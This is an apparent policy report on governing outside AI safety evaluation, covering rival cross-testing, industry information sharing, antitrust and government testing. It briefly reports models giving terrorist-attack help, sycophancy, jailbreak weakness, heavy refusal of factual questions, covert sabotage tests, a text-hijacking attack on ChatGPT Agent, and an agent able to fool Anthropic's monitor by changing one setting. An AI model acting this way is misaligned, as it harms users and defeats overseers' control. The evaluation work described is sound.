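Anthropic set different conditions for Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations used its Mythos Preview model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentary from July 2026, says that members shared sensitive technical information and had exclusive access to the model. Anthropic had good reason to keep a model with such strong hacking abilities away from criminals, but exclusive access also gives the companies it invites an advantage. The commentary cites an earlier analysis arguing that the arrangement could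 break antitrust law.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used the paid public interfaces for software developers, and each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its own models to keep them from interrupting the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, and people using ChatGPT or the Claude app might have seen safer behaviour.

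Anthropic concluded that no model from either company was egregiously misaligned, but it saw worrying behaviour from all of them. In simulations, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with tasks such as planning a terrorist attack, often after a single direct request. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise). GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 were especially likely to end up encouraging users who seemed delusional. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models.

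OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the instructions of whoever had set them up when a user tried to override those instructions. They were worse than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, at resisting jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's safeguards. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements.

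Anthropic and OpenAI both warned against precise comparisons, because each had built its tests for its own models. Anthropic's main set-up handled software tools in a way that suited Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with the tools in about 6% of transcripts. In a separate test of secret sabotage, Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributed most of that difference to its own software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between steps.

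OpenAI's tests could make Claude look too good. In one, the company replayed to Claude conversations in which people had tricked OpenAI's models. Claude did well, but people looking for Claude's own weaknesses might have found different tricks that worked.

Unlike an evaluator that hopes to be invited back, a rival has a reason to be too harsh, because it may win customers by making the other company look bad. In this exercise, each company knew that the other was about to publish too, which gave both a reason to be fair. They also exchanged results beforehand to avoid serious misunderstandings. This arrangement could also have led them to go easy on each other, but the findings about terrorist attacks and Claude's refusals suggest that they didn't entirely do so.

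The cooperation also survived a commercial dispute. That summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude but kept access open for safety testing. Rivals can protect joint safety work by treating it separately from their other business, though Anthropic could have withdrawn both kinds of access.

The exercise did not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI had released by the time the two reports appeared on 27 August. Anthropic expected closely coordinated tests to remain a small part of its safety work, because they take a lot of organising and require experience with another company's models. It thought publishing test materials was a better way to reach many developers. Published tests are easier to share, but a developer can train its next model to pass them.

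By September 2026, three of the largest AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had been cooperating on safety for several weeks, according to OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

### What rivals share through the Frontier Model Forum

Competitors can also warn each other about dangers without testing each other's models. The main channel for this is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body launched in 2023. Its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement that covers three kinds of information, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains:

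- Weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Rivals in research alliances often narrow the scope of their joint work. The Frontier Model Forum does this too, but it also restricts how members may use what they learn. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published by the Forum, lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. For example, a company that learns of a jailbreak may use that information to strengthen its safeguards or design new tests. The Forum has also set up legal and technical protections for members' intellectual property.

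Limits on use are hard to enforce. Engineers who learn how a rival's model fails can't forget it when they design their next product, and the rival would struggle to prove that they had used it. A company could also free ride by reading everyone else's warnings and contributing few of its own. The agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how well it deals with either problem.

Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum had arranged for researchers at other member companies to hear about jailbreaks Anthropic was publishing and OpenAI's reports on malicious users. By February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes.

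The Forum says this sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it does not describe any specific flaw that a company fixed. It has good reason not to publish working attacks, but it could publish how many warnings members exchanged and how quickly they acted on them, which would help outsiders judge whether the agreement works.

Developers might share less if sharing got them in trouble with the government. The Frontier Model Forum therefore argues that telling other companies about a problem should not trigger a duty to report it to a regulator. This seems right for near misses, which companies could otherwise keep to themselves. But the Forum represents companies that would have to report, and its approach could leave a regulator unaware of early warnings that six developers have discussed.

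In August 2026, an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations, set up by the chipmaker Nvidia, proposed a much wider exchange. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a draft under which organisations would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, and anyone affected would receive prompt notice. No single company could control the group's findings. Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, expects reports of near misses to be the most useful because organisations never publish them.

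An exchange like this might have helped with Irregular's faulty test environments, which affected both Anthropic and OpenAI. A larger group sees more incidents but is more likely to leak, so developers might reasonably tell 120 organisations about a misconfigured network but tell only the Forum's members about a jailbreak that still works.

### Where antitrust law draws the line

Rivals who meet to discuss safety can easily end up discussing their products and plans. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a safety motive alone does not make an agreement legal. Courts judge many joint projects under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

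Developers probably face little legal risk when they share technical information about threats, and can also test models together if they limit what they exchange. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats discussions of model capabilities, release dates and spending on training as riskier, and an agreement to slow development is riskier still.

The Forum needs to be careful about what its members share, because they have agreed to exchange information about dangerous capabilities. A warning that models can now help someone make a pathogen is easy to justify, but telling competitors how well an unreleased model writes software would be much harder to justify.

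In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of paying customers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, reducing the value of subscriptions. As evidence, the plaintiffs cite an essay by Dario Amodei calling for an industry-wide slowdown, which the other companies' leaders publicly supported the same day. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers asked governments to support a slowdown.

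The subscribers object to rivals slowing down together, not to a company slowing down on its own. The case therefore poses little direct threat to joint research or cross-tests, though it could make company lawyers more cautious about any meeting between competitors.

Amodei's essay asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who used to lead the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine cooperation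 on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise writes that developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests. But they have had little official guidance on the limits. In December 2024 the government withdrew guidelines describing which collaborations between competitors were safe. The Justice Department and the FTC were still working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

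For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, consulted antitrust experts, who considered the hardest case, an agreement between rivals to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most preferred guidance to an exemption. One said that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that harmed competition. Another feared that technology would soon make any exemption passed by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies can revise or withdraw guidance more easily. At least one was willing to accept a formal exemption.

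Several sources suggest that developers ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells a company whether the department currently intends to challenge a planned project. The department and the Federal Trade Commission could also model new guidance on their 2014 statement about cybersecurity, which reassured companies that they could share technical details of attacks. Neither a letter nor guidance would stop customers from suing, although judges might find the agencies' view persuasive. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the main US law protecting joint research, offers only partial protection for agreements to slow development.

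Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create their own safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Shared standards could spare developers from negotiating each joint test from scratch. But *The "Safety" Cartel* warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model passes it. The three companies could reduce this risk by publishing the reasons for each threshold and letting smaller developers challenge it.

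## What do governments, laws and standards add to private agreements?

Partners can write fewer controls into their agreement when an outside party will punish cheating. A firm that trusts the courts to enforce a secrecy clause has less need for a joint committee to monitor every exchange. Consistent with this, the telecommunications firms Sampson studied chose joint ventures more often when a partner came from a country with weak courts.

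In the earlier threshold example, light governance cost 10 + 6h and heavy governance cost 40 + 2h, where h is the hazard. At a hazard of 10, light governance cost 70 and heavy governance cost 60. Suppose reliable courts cut the loss under a light agreement from 6 to 4 per unit of hazard. Light governance would then cost 50 at the same hazard, and the threshold for choosing heavy governance would rise from 7.5 to 15.

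But courts enforce bad terms as well as good ones. If an NDA lets a developer suppress an evaluator's findings, reliable enforcement makes the suppression more effective. Ordinary contract law therefore protects developers from leaks better than it protects the public from having findings withheld. Governments can compensate by testing models themselves or requiring certain contract terms, and evaluators can agree on their own standards.

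### Testing agreements with governments

The US government's AI testing body is part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums of understanding with it in 2024, though such documents usually record intentions rather than enforceable duties. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements by May 2026, and that the centre still had no permanent legal basis.

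Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements that month. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that the centre tests models before and after release, often using versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the testing can happen in classified facilities. Private evaluators can rarely offer this. A biologist without a security clearance may not recognise that a model has described a secret method, and officials could not tell her. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

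In 2025, the centre tested ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. OpenAI's other protections seemed to make the flaws harmless, but the testers then combined them with a hijacking attack, in which text that the agent reads takes control of its behaviour. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had fixed the flaws within one business day of the centre's report.

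In that test both sides wanted the same result, as partners in a research alliance do. The case is harder when a government evaluator finds a danger the developer can't fix before its launch date. The centre has no power to stop the launch.

The UK AI Security Institute also works through voluntary agreements. Microsoft signed one in May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. The institute has about eight times the funding of its American counterpart, which has $10 million a year.

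### The classified threshold

In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a second, more secretive arrangement. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order calls for protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and rules out using this part to create a mandatory licence.

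The director decides using classified tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets and applies the standard, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from developers, so they would avoid one of the main weaknesses of private evaluation. But the extra step would take time, and 30 days is already short.

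The administration finished the voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. In a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition argued that Congress needed to see the framework while writing its own rules. There is a strong case for hiding the test questions, because a developer could train a model to pass them, but a much weaker one for hiding the procedure, such as who may see a model and what happens if it does badly.

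### Independent of developers, but not of politics

A government evaluator doesn't need a developer's money, but it depends on politicians. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head. The government hired one director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's leaders to report to it informally. In October the administration was also planning to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

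Critics quoted by AP fear that officials could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders are unlikely to notice softened findings while the centre publishes nothing.

Developers also have reason to be careful, because a government that receives their unreleased models may be their customer, regulator and opponent in court. During its agreement with the centre, Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons.

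Government evaluators could publish more without revealing anything dangerous. According to UK AISI's summary of its advice, the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends explaining clearly what a test was for and how it worked, while withholding hazardous data and details of successful attacks.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules deal directly with outside evaluation or with the safety plans that describe it:

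| Rule | Legal force | Terms on outside evaluation | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | A voluntary way to comply with the binding AI Act | "Adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models that pose systemic risks | The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or an early search finds nobody qualified |
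| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Binding; the terms here apply to developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million a year | Publish the company's approach to "using third parties to assess" catastrophic risks, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" with each new model | The developer may redact trade secrets and details that affect security or public safety |
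| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Binding on large developers | Published safety plans and incident reports, largely on California's model | Similar redactions |

The EU code has the strongest terms, but their effect depends largely on who counts as a qualified evaluator. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still asking experts what qualifications and independence evaluators should have (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). It has since presented a workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Without a settled definition, a developer could choose a friendly consultancy, or reject demanding evaluators and say that it found nobody suitable. The code also calls for appropriate access without explaining what that means in practice.

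SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published plans, so a promise to bring in an outside evaluator can become a legal duty. But the law doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators, and a company could probably comply by publishing a plan that gives them a very small role. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. Their lawyers may also promise less to avoid creating a legal duty.

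California's rules on redaction resemble METR's practice in its reviews of Anthropic. A developer must describe, where possible, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. A developer that makes an unjustified redaction therefore risks someone reading the original later.

The state laws may not last in their present form. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft in Congress would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws.

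### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 goes further than California's law in one respect, because every signatory promised to use an outside auditor or evaluator. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of control, in which the company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outsider assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results.

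Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, auditors should assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". A company with weak controls could pass if those controls worked as designed. Auditors also need to ask whether the design is good enough, but that wording doesn't require them to.

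On 3 December the companies agreed that each should form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" for a board committee to meet by then, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

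The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor who arrives early could persuade a company to set higher standards, but would later have to judge standards it had helped write. Each company also appears free to choose its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the reform.

### A standard written by evaluators

Evaluators have tried to fill some of these gaps themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, released a standard for evaluators, AEF-1, at its public launch, according to the event page for Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. For example, the developer must not have "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Evaluators complete a checklist that readers can compare with the published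 results.

The AI Evaluator Forum lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of the standard. All three are evaluators, and a standard that only evaluators adopt can't force a developer to open its records. It can still help evaluators negotiate, because a small evaluator can more easily refuse a bad contract if its competitors would refuse it too.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard leaves large gaps. The checklist's question about staff covers only those who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses people who have just left or hope to join. METR correctly answered "No" even though one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of the company. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this example, which suggests that METR told readers more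 than the checklist required. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Another gap is that AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling the evaluator that assesses it, but doesn't expressly bar the developer's competitors from doing so. Evaluators do have to disclose a competitor's ownership stake. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public record doesn't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

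These criticisms would be easy to address. Banning everyone with recent ties to a developer might leave too few experts, but disclosing those ties would add only a few lines to a report. The standard still improves on earlier practice. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out important facts such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access, and that most regulations gave little guidance on reporting them.

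Official standards are developing more slowly. A best-practice document from the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) excludes red-teaming, tests of AI agents, and the interpretation of results, which are among the hardest parts of an embedded evaluator's work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own body, gives developers even more freedom by recommending outside assessments "where appropriate".

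### Protecting researchers from retaliation

The safe harbor that researchers requested in March 2024 would protect people who test public products without a contract. Software security testers already have legal protections, channels for reporting flaws, and rewards for finding them. Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop wanted comparable protection for AI evaluators, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

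The EU code partly provides this. Signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test released models under the code's terms and publish what they find. The evaluators must meet several conditions, such as not deliberately misusing personal data or endangering public safety. They must also follow the developer's disclosure policy, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This gives researchers a firmer deadline than OpenAI's agreements, which let the company ask for a delay.

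A developer's promise not to sue binds only that developer. It would not protect a researcher whose test accidentally broke into another organisation's computers, as happened in Irregular's tests, and it can't prevent a criminal prosecution. Someone also has to decide whether the researcher acted in good faith, and if the developer alone decides, the promise gives the least protection to researchers who have most embarrassed the developer.

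The evaluators' open letter of September 2026 asks that embedded evaluators also be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, and that funding continue after an unflattering report. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund, initially through the Frontier Model Forum. This would weaken the link between any one developer's money and an evaluator's findings, as central payments did in Gujarat. But developers should not choose who receives the money.

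### Require the terms now, or wait?

Supporters of mandatory rules point out that voluntary access depends on the developer's goodwill. A company may also hesitate to be the only one giving outside evaluators access, because it would face delays and embarrassment that its rivals avoided. Requiring every large developer to provide access would remove that disadvantage and give evaluators less reason to soften their reports in order to be invited back.

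The case for waiting is that the science of testing is still poor. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results often reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less accurate as researchers move from single models to groups of agents. A law that required today's tests could make companies keep paying for them after better ones existed. National Law Review warns that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete.

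The paperwork a law requires can outweigh its benefits to the partners. In the threshold example, suppose a new law cuts the loss under light governance from 6 to 4 per unit of hazard but adds a fixed cost of 8. The partners' lowest available cost then falls from 60 to 58 at a hazard of 10, but rises from 28 to 30 at a hazard of 3. This burden on safer projects is a reason to apply the law only to the most hazardous work. The example leaves out the public's losses, and including them would justify a wider rule.

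A law that requires developers to hire an evaluator could also create a market for cheap, lenient evaluators, as Gujarat's rules did before the reform, unless it changes who chooses and pays them.

The argument about immature science applies much more strongly to testing methods than to evaluators' rights. Lawmakers can forbid retaliation against evaluators, and let them tell the public when a developer has refused them access, without having a reliable test for deception. They could write these protections into law and leave testing methods to standards that experts can revise. A law requiring developers to admit evaluators is harder to write, because someone other than the developer would have to decide who is qualified.

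## How well do the findings on alliances fit AI safety work?

Sampson's results suggest a tempting argument for keeping agreements between AI developers and outside partners short and loose:

1. Heavy governance did more harm to research alliances than light governance did.
2. A developer and an outside partner who study a model together have formed a research alliance.
3. So they should choose light governance.

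The evidence for the first premise is weak. It comes from a fraction of 65 joint ventures, and a student thesis on Dutch solar cell alliances ranked the two mistakes in the opposite order. Even if the premise is true, the conclusion follows only if "heavy governance" means much the same thing in alliances and AI safety work, which it mostly doesn't.

### Joint ventures and evaluators

In Sampson's study, heavy governance meant a company the partners owned together. An evaluator can't own a company with the developer it assesses without losing its independence, and Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they are evaluating. By her definitions, a standard NDA and METR's employee-like access at Anthropic would both count as contracts, so her comparison is of very little help in deciding which kind of contract a developer and an evaluator should sign.

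The second premise is true of some safety work, but Sampson's finding may hold only for creative research. Running the same biology questions on every new model is mostly routine, while inventing new attacks on a safeguard is much more like research, as is a good deal of testing before release. OpenAI describes some of this testing as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods. For GPT-5, the outside tests covered scheming, offensive hacking and whether the model could help plan laboratory work. Within AI safety, Sampson's finding is most likely to apply to this kind of open-ended testing, and requiring testers to seek permission for each new idea would probably do real damage.

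The telecommunications firms also depended on each other more equally than developers and evaluators do. When one firm held back its best engineers, both firms could expect fewer inventions. An evaluator needs the developer for almost everything it studies, but the developer can usually choose another evaluator, especially if the first is a new group with no track record.

When a developer and a small evaluator sign a light contract, the developer controls whatever the contract doesn't settle, such as which records the evaluator may read. Between equal partners, such gaps are a risk to both.

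### What to count instead of patents

Sampson judged alliances by the firms' later patents, but acknowledged that patents measure a firm's inventions rather than its profits or social welfare. Safety work needs a different measure, and there is no obvious one.

Counting the flaws that evaluators find is a reasonable start. In one clearly successful project in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one result. An agent could change a single setting to make its activity look as if it came from a different source, and the monitor would then ignore it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

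Counting flaws is unfair to evaluators who examine a sound system, because if they find nothing, they may have been careless or there may have been nothing to find. Researchers in Gujarat dealt with a similar problem by measuring the same chimneys again. A developer could similarly plant faults in a copy of its monitoring system. One team would look for them under observers and approval rules, and another would look with guaranteed access and no observers. If the second team found eight of ten faults and the first found four, the developer would have evidence about how governance affects evaluators' work, which studies of patents cannot provide.

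The stakes also differ. When a committee's delays end work on an invention, the partners lose money, and someone else may invent the same thing later. A missed danger can hurt people outside the partnership, sometimes permanently. It can also do serious harm to the developer. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that it suffered "great cost and delays to frontier research" because of the attack on Hugging Face.

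Higher stakes increase both the benefit of measures that help an evaluator and the harm from measures that hinder one, so they are not in themselves a reason for heavier governance. Suppose a hidden danger would cause 1,000 units of harm, and an evaluator has a 60% chance of finding it in time to prevent it. Better access that raises the chance to 65% reduces the expected harm by 50 units. If observers and approvals lower the chance to 55%, they increase the expected harm by 50 units and also waste everyone's time.

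### Clauses that add steps and clauses that remove them

Governance can increase or reduce the work in a project, which people tend to miss when they argue about having "more" or "less" governance.

| Clause | Effect on the work | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| The developer approves the report | Adds a decision that can take weeks | Developer |
| Developer staff observe the evaluators | Uses up staff time and may make interviews less frank | Developer |
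| The evaluator may not work with rivals at the same time | Leaves fewer evaluators available | Developer |
| The evaluator gets any record it asks for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse | Removes negotiation over each request | Evaluator and public |
| The developer must answer requests and return comments by a deadline | Removes open-ended waiting | Evaluator and public |
| The evaluator may publish without permission | Removes a decision | Evaluator and public |

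A contract with all three protections for evaluators would be longer than a standard NDA, and a researcher who counted clauses would call it heavier, but the people doing the work would need fewer permissions. Sampson's worry about committees and vetoes applies to the developer's right to approve a report, but it is no reason to leave out a deadline for comments.

Deadlines help only if they apply to the developer rather than the evaluators. Giving the developer five days to produce a transcript speeds up the investigation. Limiting the whole investigation to five days may ruin it because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a fixed end date can discourage evaluators from following up an unexpected finding.

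Some controls also make wider access possible. A developer that refuses to send its training records to an evaluator's office may be willing to show them on a company laptop in its own building. Vetting the evaluator and issuing the laptop takes time once, and the evaluator may then be able to read records that no remote arrangement would have covered. Charnock and colleagues consider this wider access the main benefit of embedding evaluators.

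Exclusivity is the hardest of the developer's protections to defend on these grounds. It would reduce leaks, but if a field has few qualified teams, each exclusive agreement also takes away another developer's chance of a second opinion. A waiting period before an evaluator may take a job with a competitor does less damage. US law requires some senior bank examiners to wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised.

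The right to describe redactions adds a little work, but METR's latest assessment suggests that it is worth it. In October 2026, Anthropic said that it could require only narrowly defined redactions. But three weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster.

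METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers when a conclusion depended on something Anthropic had removed. It added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which took some care because describing a redaction can reveal what was removed. Without the right to describe the gaps, METR would have had to publish conclusions with most of their support missing and no explanation. Readers still can't check the reasoning, which matters because METR says much of the withheld evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

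### What has bureaucracy cost AI safety work?

There is little direct evidence, only a few dates, some lists of tasks and one well-documented investigation. Neither the developers nor their evaluators seem to have published how many hours they spent negotiating contracts and redactions, even for METR's pilot in March 2026.

Access takes weeks or months to arrange. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI signed its four agreements on 16 November. Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September, before the two had settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic's partnerships with evaluators other than METR were still at an early stage. Bargaining presumably took up only part of this time, since people were also doing other things.

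According to Charnock and colleagues, the developer may have to vet the evaluators, issue computers, supervise their workspace and escort them to sensitive systems, which takes time from its engineers, lawyers, security staff and managers. Tests of a live monitoring system can also set off false alarms, so someone has to label the evaluators' activity. Much of this resembles what a company does for any new employee. The burden is probably heavier for the evaluators, who may have to take people off other tests and research. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to substantially outweigh these burdens. They may be right, but they are arguing for embedded evaluation and don't estimate the staff time.

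They also suggest using template contracts and having one person at the developer coordinate the whole assessment, both of which would cost very little. A template would help small partners most, because a nonprofit with five employees needs about as many hours of legal advice to check a contract as METR does.

The best-documented delay occurred during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and too much governance doesn't seem to have caused most of it. A clause guaranteeing the investigators a complete set of transcripts at the start might have saved two trips. The five days of edits and redactions at the end count as bureaucracy, though some of that time may have prevented errors.

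There is even less evidence that heavy terms shut out small partners. Nobody seems to have counted the organisations that turned down an agreement because of its terms, or that never received an offer.

### Do bureaucratic costs stay fixed?

Sampson's assumption that bureaucratic costs don't rise with the hazard looks doubtful in AI safety work. An evaluator with access to unreleased models needs stricter secrecy rules. METR's rules also cover its funding, policy work and relationships with developers, so people who never work with an unreleased model must follow them too. Developers will also have more to redact from the drafts of evaluators who see more secrets.

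Experience may reduce the burden of running a joint venture. In Sampson's data, firms that had been in an alliance before produced far more patents from joint ventures than newcomers did, while experience made no significant difference in contract-based alliances. Her estimate implies more than eight times as many patents, which is too large to take literally, and it is significant only at the 10% level. But the direction is plausible, because people who have served on a joint committee know which decisions don't need a meeting.

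Partners can also avoid paying for the same preparations twice by keeping a team in place. Suppose it costs 20 to vet a team and set up its access, and 8 per quarter to keep it there. A standing team then costs 52 in its first year. Preparing for separate visits would cost 40 for two and 60 for three, so the standing team is cheaper if the developer would otherwise need at least three visits that year. The developer can also respond faster when something goes wrong, because the contract is already signed and the investigators know the systems.

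### Three cases

The threshold model can show how these differences affect the choice of terms. All the numbers here are invented. As in the earlier example, a basic contract costs the partners 10 + 6h, where h is the hazard. They can add two separate packages to it:

- Leak controls, such as observers and exclusivity, add 30 to the partners' fixed cost and cut their loss from 6 to 2 per unit of hazard.
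- Evaluator's rights, meaning guaranteed access, deadlines for the developer and freedom to publish, add 4. This covers the extra negotiation and the developer's embarrassment at some of the findings, minus the time that the rights save later.

The public loses 3 per unit of hazard when the evaluator lacks these rights and 1 when it has them. Leak controls don't change the public's loss. This example separates the protections that the earlier one combined in a single heavy package to protect everyone.

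The hazard is 1 for a test of a public model, 6 for a test before release in which the evaluator reads the model's raw reasoning, and 12 for embedded evaluation. In each cell, the first number is the cost to the partners and the second includes the public's losses:

| Terms | Public model | Before release | Embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic contract | 16 / 19 | 46 / 64 | 82 / 118 |
| Basic contract and evaluator's rights | 20 / 21 | 50 / 56 | 86 / 98 |
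| Basic contract and leak controls | 42 / 45 | 52 / 70 | 64 / 100 |
| Basic contract and both packages | 46 / 47 | 56 / 62 | 68 / 80 |

Partners who consider only their own costs would use the basic contract for the public model and the pre-release test, and would add leak controls for embedded evaluation. They would never add the evaluator's rights, because those cost them 4 and save them nothing.

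Counting the public's losses changes two of the three answers. The basic contract is still best for the public model, but the test before release should include the evaluator's rights, and embedded evaluation should include both the rights and the leak controls. The rights are worth adding whenever the hazard is above 4/2 = 2. The threshold for leak controls stays at 30/4 = 7.5, because in this example they protect only the partners. The public's interest therefore justifies more governance of the test before release, but it doesn't justify adding observers.

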